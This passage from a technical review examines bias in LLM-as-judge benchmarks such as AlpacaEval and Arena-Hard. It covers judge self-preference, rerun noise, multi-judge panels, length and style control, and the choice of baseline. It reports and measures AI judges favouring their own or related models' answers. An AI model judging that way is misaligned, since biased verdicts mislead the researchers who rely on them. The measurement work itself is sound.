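AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard don't show the judge which model wrote each answer, so the first result is more relevant. But it is weak evidence that GPT-4o was neutral. The test set had only 100 questions, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points. Both judges also saw a reference answer from GPT-4, with instructions to consider how closely each answer matched it. This could have biased both judges in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal a shared bias.

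The bias may not have helped GPT-4, either. The fine-tuned models had learned from GPT-4's answers and matched the references more closely than GPT-4's new answers did. They scored 0.533 and 0.514 on METEOR, a measure of shared wording, while GPT-4 scored 0.375.

### The same judge, run twice

Differences between judges are hard to interpret unless we know how much the results vary when the same judge is run again. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Louise Yorke measured this variation on 500 hard prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, GPT-4.1 mini as the challenger and o3-mini as the baseline. GPT-4.1 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the average of the two verdicts determined whether the prompt counted as a win, a loss or a tie. Yorke used a fixed version of the judge at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness, and ran it three times on one day in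 October 2026.

The challenger scored 52.8%, 54.0% and 53.5%. Between any two of these runs, an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome. The table compares this with two other judges, which Yorke had run once each in May, and with a shorter prompt that asked GPT-4.1 for only its verdict:

| Change | Change in the challenger's score (points) | Prompts with a different outcome | Wins that became losses, or the reverse |
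|---|---|---|---|
| None, same day | 0.5 to 1.2 | 21.2% | 2.0% |
| None, May and August | 0.10 | 20.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.18 | 38.3% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 3.97 lower | 35.0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with the shorter prompt | 4.09 lower | 41.6% | 4.0% |

The score is stable because the changes mostly cancel. Between the first two October runs, the verdict moved towards the challenger on 56 prompts and towards the baseline on 49. Most of these changes were into or out of a tie. Still, a one-point difference can change a model's rank on a leaderboard. When Yorke added GPT-4.1 mini to the published results of 27 other models, using Arena-Hard's own scoring, it ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs.

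Gemini gave almost the same overall score as GPT-4.1 did, but a different outcome on 38.3% of prompts. Rerunning GPT-4.1 would have changed about half that many outcomes. The rest are real disagreements between the judges, but they did not favour either side on balance.

Claude's shift of 3.97 points is too large to be rerun noise. One explanation is that GPT-4.1 favours GPT-4.1 mini, which is probably more closely related to it than o3-mini is. Both sides come from OpenAI, so a general preference for OpenAI models would mostly cancel out, and this experiment provides little evidence about how GPT-4.1 judges challengers from other companies.

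The shift may also be unrelated to authorship. A prompt that asked GPT-4.1 for only a verdict, dropping the request for a draft answer and several other instructions, lowered the score by about as much as switching to Claude. The judges' settings also differed. Gemini ran without its internal reasoning, and Claude had a lower limit on output length. In an unfinished run, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the score by 2.34 points on 123 prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash changed it by only 0.10 on the same prompts.

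On one programming task, noise could easily be mistaken for favouritism. In May, GPT-4.1 gave a decisive win to GPT-4.1 mini's program, which failed all three of the task's examples, over o3-mini's program, which passed them all. Claude and Gemini both chose o3-mini's program. Without a rerun, this would look like GPT-4.1 favouring a smaller model from its own family, but GPT-4.1 reversed its verdict when the comparison was rerun in August.

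The size of these shifts matters for papers that claim to beat a baseline. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA (2025) trained the open model Qwen3-32B with a new kind of feedback, raising its Arena-Hard v2.0 score from 44.0% to 55.6%. They conclude that it matches or exceeds o3-mini, the baseline, on general benchmarks. A four-point shift from a different judge would remove most of the model's 5.6-point margin over 50%. Their comparison with the same model trained using a standard reward model, which scored 47.5%, is safer because a judge's bias toward o3-mini would lower both scores by similar amounts.

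### Which judge agrees best with people

For Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues compared several judges' rankings of 20 models with Chatbot Arena's, keeping GPT-4-0314 as the baseline. In the table, typical displacement is the square root of the average squared difference between a model's rank from the judge and its rank in Chatbot Arena, which expresses the Spearman coefficient in places. For confident agreement, each pair of models counts +1 if the judge and human voters both order it confidently and in the same way, −1 if they confidently disagree, and 0 if either leaves the order uncertain.

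| Judge | Developer shared with the baseline | Spearman correlation | Typical displacement | Confident agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | yes | 0.932 | 2.1 places | 90.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | no | 0.952 | 1.8 places | 84.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | no | 0.770 | 3.9 places | 66.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | no | 0.705 | 4.4 places | 65.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together | one of two | 0.965 | 1.5 places | 91.5% |

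Of the three judges from other developers, only Gemini has a higher correlation with human judgments than GPT-4 Turbo, and it has lower confident agreement. If the shared developer were the main source of error, all three should match people better than GPT-4 Turbo does. Choosing Claude 3 Opus to avoid the overlap would have nearly doubled the typical displacement.

Claude separated 83.7% of model pairs with non-overlapping confidence intervals, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 87.4%, so many of its disagreements with people were not near-ties. It may have favored different kinds of answers than people did, or it may have been worse at judging difficult technical answers. The correlations alone do not show which.

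Combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini gave the highest correlation, though the gain over Gemini alone is only about a third of a place. Li and colleagues also report that the combination reduces self-preference. GPT-4 Turbo alone ranked five OpenAI models an average of 0.6 places higher than humans did, and four Claude models 0.8 places lower. With both judges, the OpenAI models ranked an average of 0.4 places lower than in the human rankings, and the Claude models 0.4 places higher.

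Adding the second judge brought the averages for the two companies closer to zero and removed the tilt towards OpenAI, but it did not make the nine models' ranks more accurate. The models were an average of 0.78 places from their human ranks, in either direction, with GPT-4 Turbo alone and 0.89 with both judges. Claude 2.1, for example, went from one place too low to three places too high. The improvement in the overall correlation probably came from the other eleven models.

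### How averaging dilutes favour

Suppose three judges compare a baseline with an equally good challenger, and some of the judges favour the baseline by 0.4 in log-odds. The panel can average the three win rates, or it can take a majority vote on each prompt. If every prompt is an even contest and the judges vote independently, the challenger's score is:

| Judges that favour the baseline | Average of the win rates | Majority vote |
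|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| One of three | 46.7% | 45.1% |
| Two of three | 43.4% | 40.1% |
| All three | 40.1% | 35.4% |

Averaging divides one judge's bias by the number of judges on the panel, and the bias disappears only if another judge has an equal bias in the opposite direction. When all three judges share the bias, averaging does not reduce it.

Majority voting makes the result worse in every row with a biased judge. If one judge is biased, its vote decides every prompt on which the other two disagree. If all three are slightly biased in the same direction, the majority vote is more lopsided than a single judge's, as if it came from one more consistent judge with the same preference. Real judges agree more often than independent ones would, so they would split less often and the last column would be less extreme.

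The order of two challengers depends on how much the panel favours each of them on average. Adding a judge from another company helps if that judge does not share the first judge's preferences, but the new judge can also favour models from its own developer.

Shared errors also limit how much a panel can reduce noise. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the panel's average is only as precise as that of

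n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Guneet Kohli with the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By this formula, nine judges are worth two if their errors have a correlation of about 0.44. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the total above 2.3.

### Twenty judges and one baseline

Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Council*, used a much larger panel of 20 models from eight organisations. The models wrote advice on 100 interpersonal dilemmas and then judged one another's answers. Every comparison used the same baseline, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-32B, which was also one of the 20 judges.

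Twelve of the 19 models other than the baseline gave themselves a higher score than the full panel did. The baseline is excluded because its score is 50% whoever judges it. If each model had been equally likely to score itself above or below the panel's score, 12 or more would have scored themselves above it about 18% of the time, so the count is weak evidence of a general self-preference. The rankings also stayed similar when the researchers removed the comparisons in which models judged themselves. With 20 judges, a model that raises its own win rate by 10 points raises its panel average by only half a point.

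Any self-preference by the baseline probably had little effect on the other models' scores, because the panel counted inconsistent verdicts as ties and Qwen1.5-32B gave consistent verdicts on only 23.5% of pairs when the order of the answers changed.

Qwen1.5-110B, a larger version of the baseline, surprisingly came first with 65.6%, ahead of GPT-4o at 59.2%. At the time, Chatbot Arena ranked GPT-4o first and Qwen1.5-110B 20th. Favouritism by the three Qwen judges is an unlikely explanation because they made up 15% of the panel, so each would have had to lower GPT-4o's win rate by about 43 points to create the whole gap.

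Zhao and colleagues suspect that Qwen1.5-110B gained an advantage from being compared with a smaller version of the same model, which they call successor bias. If two related models answer in a similar way, the better one may win more consistently than it would against an unrelated opponent. Bakshi and colleagues found something similar in human votes, where the log-odds between versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as expected. Dividing Qwen1.5-110B's log-odds by 1.37 would lower its score to 61.6%, which would remove more than half of its lead over GPT-4o but leave it ahead. Adding more judges would not remove this advantage, because they would all compare the same two answers.

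The judges may also have shared a preference for longer answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro finished last with answers averaging 115 words, while its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, finished fourth with 228. The instructions suggested a limit of 250 words, and the four lowest-ranked models all averaged fewer than 200. Such a preference is not necessarily a mistake, since a short answer to a personal dilemma may really be less helpful.

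The researchers also asked 102 people to judge answers from nine of the models. The full panel's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking. Two smaller panels, one with the smallest models and one with four of the strongest, each reached 0.88. With nine models, as few as two swaps between neighbours in the ranking can account for that difference. A single judge, DBRX Instruct, matched the full panel with 0.917.

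The panel's clearer advantage was in telling models apart. It separated 90.5% of model pairs (meaning their confidence intervals did not overlap), compared with 53.3% for the average judge and 71% for the panel of small models. But the 90.5% comes from counting all 20 judges' votes separately. If the resampling treats votes on the same two answers as independent, the intervals will be too narrow. When the panel cast one majority vote per comparison, it separated 73.7% of pairs, the same as Mistral Large alone.

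In simulations with different panel sizes, adding a judge helped little beyond about nine judges and 50 prompts. Larger panels were also less affected by unreliable judges, but the simulated unreliable judges voted at random, and random votes tend to cancel. Votes don't cancel this way when the judges all favour the same baseline.

### Four families judging one another

The four-family experiment by Awuni and colleagues also shows how a panel's make-up affects its verdicts. The Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi judges each compared the families' answers to 194 prompts, for 9,312 judgments in total.

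The table gives each family's win rate against the other three. The last column is the average across all four judges, calculated from the previous two columns.

| Family | Win rate from its own judge | Average from the other judges | Difference in points | Average from all four judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 56.3% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 51.7% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 48.0% |
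| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 44.0% |

The average difference is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. This is slightly larger than a judge's actual bias, because in every comparison one of the other three judges is related to the opponent. The first column gives a more accurate estimate. A neutral judge would give the four families an average of 50%, since every win for one family is a loss for another. These judges gave their own families an average of 55.1%, so an equally good challenger facing a baseline from the judge's family would score about 45%.

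Averaging the four judges leaves a quarter of each difference. Qwen, Gemma and Yi each gain about two points over the average from the other families' judges, and Llama gains about one. Because the gains are similar, the gaps between the families hardly change. The order of the families is the same whether or not a family's own judge is included.

This balance holds only for families with a judge on the panel. Suppose a model from a fifth family is compared with an equally good Qwen baseline. One of the four judges favours Qwen, and none favours the other model. If the Qwen judge lowers that model's score by about five points, its average across the panel falls by a little over one. The penalty is much smaller than with a Qwen judge alone, but it would affect every challenger from outside the panel.

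Quality differences do not seem to explain the preference. Two researchers agreed on a verdict for 266 of 400 pairs, and controlling for their verdicts barely changed the estimated family preference. A separate run with smaller judges at full numerical precision gave an average difference of 6.6 points. But the size of the preference depends on the judges. Removing the Qwen judge lowers the average difference to 3.7 points, while removing any one of the others leaves it between 7.1 and 9.1.

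Many of the verdicts also depended on the order of the answers. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs. A judge that made only random errors, choosing the better answer with probability p each time, would contradict itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The Gemma judge contradicted itself in 78.8% of pairs, which fits a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time.

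The researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties. Among only the pairs with consistent verdicts, the family difference was 21.1 points, about three times as large as when contradictory pairs were included. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a benchmark that averages both orders, because contradictory pairs also count towards its win rates.

Changing the panel often changed the winner of individual comparisons. A panel in which one judge was related to one of the candidates gave a different outcome from a balanced panel of all four families in 18.5% of cases. Family preference may not explain all of these differences, because any change of judges will change some close calls. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family. The Gemma judge alone disagreed with the balanced panel in 58.3% of cases, but much of that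 disagreement probably came from its tendency to choose the first answer.

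## Regression studies: adjusting win rates for length and style

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline in AlpacaEval 2.0, writes longer answers than most of its leading challengers. Some of what looks like a judge favouring its own answers may therefore be a preference for length. A regression can estimate that part using only the existing verdicts and the lengths of the stored answers. The preference that remains after this adjustment still combines differences in answer quality with the judge's favouring of its own answers.

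### How the length-controlled win rate works

Dubois and colleagues model the judge's preference on each AlpacaEval instruction as the sum of three terms:

log-odds that the judge prefers m to b = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The first term is the difference in strength between challenger m and baseline b, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The second is the effect of length, where d is the challenger's answer length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of this difference, and φ_m is how strongly length affects this challenger's results. Tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. In the third term, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and the ψ values are how strongly difficulty affects each model.

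The researchers first fit one regression to all the models on the leaderboard to estimate each instruction's difficulty. They then keep those difficulties fixed and fit the other coefficients separately for each challenger, so adding a new model never changes an old score. A weak penalty pulls φ_m towards zero, so the model term explains as much as it can before the length term does.

To get the length-controlled win rate, they set d to zero on every instruction and average the predicted probabilities. Suppose a challenger has a model term of −0.5 and a φ of 0.8, and on one instruction its answer is 700 characters shorter than the baseline's. The standard deviation is 1,000 characters, and the instruction term is 0.2:

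| Term | With the actual lengths | With equal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Model | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Length, 0.8 × tanh(−0.7) | −0.48 | 0 |
| Instruction | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Total log-odds | −0.78 | −0.30 |
| Probability of winning | 31.4% | 42.6% |

The adjustment raises this prediction by 11 points. The model term stays at −0.5, whether quality or the judge's favour produced it.

### One model at three lengths

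In the most telling test, GPT-4 Turbo was judge, baseline and challenger at once. Dubois and colleagues told the challenger to be as concise as possible, or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the results with its standard answers:

| Instruction to the challenger | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

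GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers on both sides, so authorship cannot explain the differences in the raw scores. Asking for concise answers lowered the log-odds by 1.2, three times the self-preference of 0.4 used in the theory section's examples. Length and the content that comes with it can therefore outweigh a self-preference of that size. The test does not measure self-preference, because it would help both sides equally and cancel out.

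The adjustment shrinks the range from 41 points to 10. That reduction may be too large, depending on why the concise answers lost. If they left out something useful, the judge was right to reject them, and people would too.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, checked this with 25 raters from the technology industry. They kept GPT-4 Turbo as judge and baseline, and gave three challengers similar instructions. A third instruction, "quality enhancement", asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

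| Challenger | Instruction | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | quality enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | concise | 5.7% | 11.1% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | detailed | 46.1% | 50.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | quality enhancement | 53.5% | 56.5% | 42.6% |
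| Qwen1.5 72B | concise | 9.2% | 13.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | detailed | 45.5% | 42.7% | 38.5% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | quality enhancement | 46.6% | 48.9% | 40.6% |

People disliked the concise answers even more than the judge did. The raw score is closer than the length-controlled score to the human score in every row, with an average difference of 3.9 points compared with 13.6.

This is not quite a fair test of the adjustment, which estimates the win rate if the answers were equally long. Hu and colleagues also tested this directly, by having GPT-4 Turbo write baseline answers in five length ranges and comparing each challenger's answer with one of similar length. GPT-4 Turbo's concise, detailed and quality-enhanced answers then had win rates of 28.4%, 55.4% and 57.8% with the judge, and human evaluators' results were within about a point of these. The regression's estimates were 35.2%, 54.1%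 and 49.4%. It was close for the detailed answers, but about seven points too high for the concise ones and eight too low for the quality-enhanced ones, so it missed the benefit of the quality-enhancement prompt. The two methods differ slightly, since matching changes the baseline's length and the regression estimates the effect of changing the challenger's.

The regression is least reliable when the two models' answer lengths hardly overlap. Hu and colleagues scored the answers from the five length ranges against the standard baseline, which averages 364 words. The adjusted scores for the four shorter ranges stayed between 43.8% and 54.3%. For the longest answers, averaging 913 words, the raw score was still 67.0%, but the adjusted score fell to 36.2%. Very long answers may be worse, but the method probably also contributes to the drop. If the challenger's answer is much longer on nearly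 every instruction, the tanh value is almost always close to 1. The length term is then nearly constant, so the regression has little basis for separating it from the model term.

### A rough estimate of GPT-4 Turbo's self-preference

The controlled experiments did not settle whether GPT-4 Turbo favours its own answers. The same table allows a rough check because it includes human win rates for challengers from other developers. If the judge favoured its own baseline more than people did, its raw win rates for Llama and Qwen should have been lower than the human ones, but they were higher in five of six rows.

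The judge also rewarded length slightly more than people did, which could hide some self-preference. GPT-4 Turbo's own rows show the size of this extra reward, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote both answers and any self-preference cancels. Across the two instructions that produced longer answers, the judge's raw win rate was higher than the human one by an average of 3.8 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 3.9 for Llama, and lower by 0.3 for Qwen. A self-preference of 0.4 would have lowered the judge's win rates for Llama and Qwen by about 10 points each in these fairly even contests. The average reduction appears to be about two points, which is within random error.

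This is the double difference from the theory section with people as the second judge, so it cannot detect any taste the raters shared with GPT-4 Turbo. With only two rivals, it also provides little evidence about other challengers. But it makes a self-preference as strong as 0.4 look unlikely for this judge on these prompts.

### Effects on the leaderboard

The rise in AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 means that a model's typical distance from its place in the human ranking fell from 3.8 places to 2.2. Dubois and colleagues give a p-value of 0.07 for the improvement, so the adjustment would probably, though not certainly, help with a different set of models. Simpler corrections raised the correlation less, to 0.96 when the win rate was divided by a function of length and to 0.95 when it was averaged separately over instructions where the challenger's answer was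 longer and those where it was shorter.

Models with shorter answers gained the most:

| Model | Average length in characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +0.51 |
| GPT-4-0314 | 1,371 | 22.1% | 35.3% | +0.65 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | +0.58 |
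| GPT-4-0613 | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +0.84 |
| Snorkel's version of Mistral | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −0.22 |

Claude 3 Opus rose five places, and GPT-4-0613 rose 20. Snorkel's model, which had been ahead of both, fell eight places and finished just behind GPT-4-0613. Removing a preference for length can change the challengers' order because it affects some challengers more than others, whereas a constant bias toward the baseline affects them all equally.

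The adjustment attributes 11.4 of the 21 points between Claude 3 Opus and the baseline to length. The remaining gap of 0.39 in log-odds could be due entirely to a self-preference of 0.4 or, if there is no self-preference, entirely to quality. The adjusted score alone is consistent with either explanation, but the comparison with human raters makes quality the more likely explanation for most of the gap.

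The correction can differ between models of similar length. Three models in the table average between 1,362 and 1,388 characters, yet their gains range from 0.51 to 0.65, because the regression estimates φ separately for each challenger. The OpenAI model gained the most of the three, but three models are too few to tell whether that is related to the judge.

### The baseline's length as the neutral point

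Setting the length difference to zero makes the baseline's length the standard for every model. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the baseline is also the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, so the adjusted score estimates how a challenger would do if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. That may not be the length the challenger's developers or users want.

The baseline can reverse the direction of the length correction. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) used the older AlpacaEval baseline, text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The paper's best model scored about 36% before length control and 17% after, a fall of 1.0 in log-odds. Most leading models' scores rise after length control when the baseline is GPT-4 Turbo, which gives long answers.

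If φ were the same for every challenger, a different neutral length would shift all their log-odds equally and leave the order almost unchanged. But if two challengers have φ values of 0.8 and 0.4, moving the neutral point to answers half a standard deviation shorter than the baseline's lowers their log-odds by 0.37 and 0.18 respectively. The second could then overtake the first if it had trailed by less than 0.19.

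*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a paper on training models with weak data, reports an unexpectedly low AlpacaEval 2.0 score for a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences. The paper suggests that length control lowered the score, because the model's answers were about 200 characters longer than those of the version it was compared with. On the leaderboard, a difference of about 670 characters corresponded to 0.5 to 0.65 in log-odds, so 200 characters would correspond to perhaps 0.2, which could explain a gap of four to five points near a 50% win rate.

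In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Arena-Hard v2.0's length control lowered the proposed method's score on hard prompts from 20.4% to 17.3% without changing any verdicts. The method's nearest competitor scored 16.9% after the adjustment. The method's 0.4-point lead is smaller than the 0.5 to 1.2 point differences Yorke found between reruns of the same judge.

Sometimes the adjustment hardly matters. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) found that raw and length-controlled win rates differed by only one or two points. This makes sense for translation, where the source text largely determines the length. The paper also advises against using the adjustment with fewer than about 400 items per comparison.

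An adjusted win rate can still be gamed. It also describes a model's average performance, so it is less useful for deciding which of two answers to a particular prompt is better. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested this with reward models, which score answers during training, and found that correcting for length across all prompts at once could leave a preference for length within a prompt, or overcorrect it.

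### Style control in Arena-Hard

Li and colleagues extended the same idea to formatting. Arena-Hard's style control adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model, namely the answer's length in tokens and the density of headers, bold text and lists. For each feature, the regression uses the relative difference between answers A and B:

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

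The researchers divide the difference in token count between two answers by their combined token count, then standardise the result. They preferred this formula to AlpacaEval's tanh because a given difference matters more between short answers. Before standardisation, the formula gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens.

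The instruction that made Llama 3.1 70B more detailed was one of several that Li and colleagues used to test style control:

| Instruction | Average tokens | Raw score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5% | 41.7% |
| As much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| As much markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9% | 34.9% |
| No markdown | 522 | 37.5% | 39.9% |
| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3% | 39.5% |

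Style control narrows the range of scores from 16.0 points to 6.8, but the markdown row suggests that it can overcorrect. Extra markdown raised the raw score by only 0.4 points, yet after style control that version scored 6.8 points below the standard one. Style control estimates one coefficient per feature across all models, so it may subtract more than the judge added for style in this version. Alternatively, the heavily formatted answers may have had worse content that the formatting hid from the judge.

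Style-controlled Arena-Hard reached a Spearman correlation of 0.986 with a style-controlled version of Chatbot Arena's ranking for hard English prompts. Without style control on either side, Arena-Hard's correlation was 0.967 with votes on hard prompts and 0.932 with votes on all kinds of English prompts. Much of the apparent gain from 0.932 to 0.986 therefore comes from comparing similar prompts, and the rest from adjusting both rankings for the same style features.

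Arena's human-preference leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same four kinds of features. A benchmark that agrees with the current default ranking therefore agrees with an estimate of what people would prefer if style were equal, not with their actual votes.

It is uncertain whether that estimate is a better measure of quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Chatbot Arena. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning when the regression included only formatting, and 11% higher odds when it also included length, vocabulary and sentence structure. These features tend to occur together, so the estimate for each depends on which others the regression includes.

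The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. But the adjusted rankings did not clearly agree better with external tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and warn against treating what remains after the adjustment as pure skill. A longer answer may win because it is more complete, in which case controlling for length removes some of the quality the benchmark was meant to measure.

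### Adjusted scores that change between computations

Style-controlled scores also depend on which other models are in the calculation. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA ran Arena-Hard v2.0's official script on existing judgments, without generating any new answers or verdicts:

| Model | Official, style-controlled | Rerun, style-controlled | No style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.0% | 50.1% | 48.0% |
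| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 35.6% | 38.1% |

Both adjusted scores fell by 7.9 points, while the unadjusted scores were the same in every environment the researchers tried. The script estimates the style coefficients from all the judgments stored on the user's computer, so two people with different collections of models get different adjusted scores. AlpacaEval avoids this problem by keeping its instruction difficulties fixed and fitting each challenger separately.

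The gap between the two models was 14.5 points in both computations, so a paper that computes all its scores in one run can still compare its own methods. But DeepSeek-R1 clearly beats the baseline, o3-mini, in the first column and only ties with it in the second. Wang and colleagues decided to report only unadjusted scores.

### Self-preference after the adjustment

Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own answers mainly because those answers are long. They used 5,364 answers from nine models, which also acted as judges, and three trained annotators scored each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores predicted. Adding AlpacaEval's tanh length term barely changed the estimates of self-preference, which suggests that length was not the main cause.

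The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this association disappeared once the regression included the human scores. People had apparently rewarded length, or the content that came with it, about as much as the judges did. The study used scores for single answers, and length may matter more when a judge sees two answers side by side. If a judge favored the style it wrote in and people did not, the study's method would also count that as self-preference.

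Self-preference may depend on length, in which case a regression can't simply add the two effects together. Pombal and colleagues found that when judges checked answers against lists of requirements, self-preference grew with answer length on both a medical and a programming benchmark. One possible reason is that longer answers are harder to evaluate. Setting the length difference to zero would not remove such an effect, because the baseline's answers would be as long as before.

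Adjusting for length and style also leaves a judge's bias towards particular challengers in place, unless that bias happens to correlate with length or formatting. Wang and colleagues avoided GPT-4.1 as a judge for Arena-Hard v2.0 because the seven models it ranked highest all came from OpenAI. GPT-4.1 placed Gemini 2.5 Pro only slightly above GPT-4.1 mini, while human voters ranked the two 1st and 34th. Some of this difference may come from the prompts, since Arena-Hard v2.0 consists mainly of programming and mathematics. But if GPT-4.1 favours OpenAI's models, a regression on length and markdown can correct for this only to the extent that those models share a format.

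Dubois and colleagues suggest adding terms to the regression to adjust for other biases. This works for features that vary between answers, but not for self-preference in AlpacaEval 2.0, because with only one judge and one baseline the regression cannot separate self-preference from the baseline's strength.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, instead tests for self-preference with an interaction term between judge and model. This term measures how much a judge raises a particular model's scores beyond what the judge's general leniency and the model's general quality would predict. Estimating it requires at least two judges, or one judge and a set of human scores.

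A measure of how familiar each answer is to the judge would be easier to add, because it varies from prompt to prompt. Awuni and colleagues added one for their open models but could not for GPT-4, because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities. The equal-familiarity prediction would also describe a challenger whose writing is as predictable to the judge as the judge's own. Few real challengers are close to that predictable, so the regression would be extrapolating, as it does for answers much longer than the baseline's.

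## Changing the opponent: other baselines and round-robin comparison

A benchmark can end the overlap and keep its judge by using a different baseline. As the theory section showed, this corrects the scores of models unrelated to the judge but not the order of the challengers. The judge's own model then becomes an ordinary challenger. If the judge favours its own answers by 0.4 in log-odds, its model scores 59.9% against an equally good neutral baseline. That would put it ahead of model X from the theory section, which is better but scores 55.0%.

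The choice of baseline also matters for a reason unrelated to favour: some opponents separate the challengers much better than others.

### Twenty-two baselines and five judges

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured this on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Five open models each judged every pairing of 22 models, which took 866,250 comparisons. For each judge, the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the pairings to get a full ranking. They then built 22 more rankings, each using only the comparisons against one model as the baseline, and checked how closely each matched the full ranking.

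These are some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as judge:

| Baseline | Kendall correlation with the full ranking | Pairs ordered differently, out of 231 | Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 5 | 0.514 |
| o3-mini | 0.948 | 6 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 11 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 20 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 21 | 0.324 |

Baselines from the middle of the ranking usually worked best. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, was the worst baseline under all five judges, whether results were compared with the judge's full ranking or the human one.

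A smaller test used 11 models and AlpacaEval's prompts, again with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The second-worst baseline was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, probably the one that AlpacaEval 2.0 uses, with a correlation of 0.782. Only Falcon 40B, a much weaker model, did worse. AlpacaEval's baseline therefore seems to be a poor choice even when the judge is a model from a different company.

The full ranking is a limited standard, because it contains all of the judge's own preferences. If DeepSeek-V3 favours a challenger, that challenger ranks too high in the full ranking as well. The comparison with people shows how much this matters. DeepSeek-V3's full ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.495 with Chatbot Arena, while its single-baseline rankings averaged 0.480. For none of the five judges did the two figures differ by more than 0.015. Eleven times as many comparisons therefore brought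 the rankings hardly any closer to human opinion than an average baseline did. (The paper's summary and its detailed results disagree in places, so differences this small mean little.)

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the baseline matters about as much as the judge. They compare the gap between the best and worst of 22 baselines with the gap between the best and worst of five judges. This exaggerates the baseline's importance, since a larger group usually has a wider range, but standard deviations support the same conclusion. The correlation with Chatbot Arena has a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.07 across baselines, and the judges' average correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.06.

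### Why strong baselines tell challengers apart badly

A prompt helps rank two challengers only if the judge gives them different verdicts against the baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call such a prompt informative. Averaged over all pairs of challengers, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3-mini. The figure for o3 would be lower if the judge did not distinguish narrow losses from heavy ones, because o3 beat every challenger on about two thirds of the prompts.

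If the judge gives only wins and losses, and two challengers each beat the baseline with probability p, independently of each other, their verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest, at 50%, when p is one half. Self-preference lowers p, just as a stronger baseline would. The table shows the effect of the 0.4 offset:

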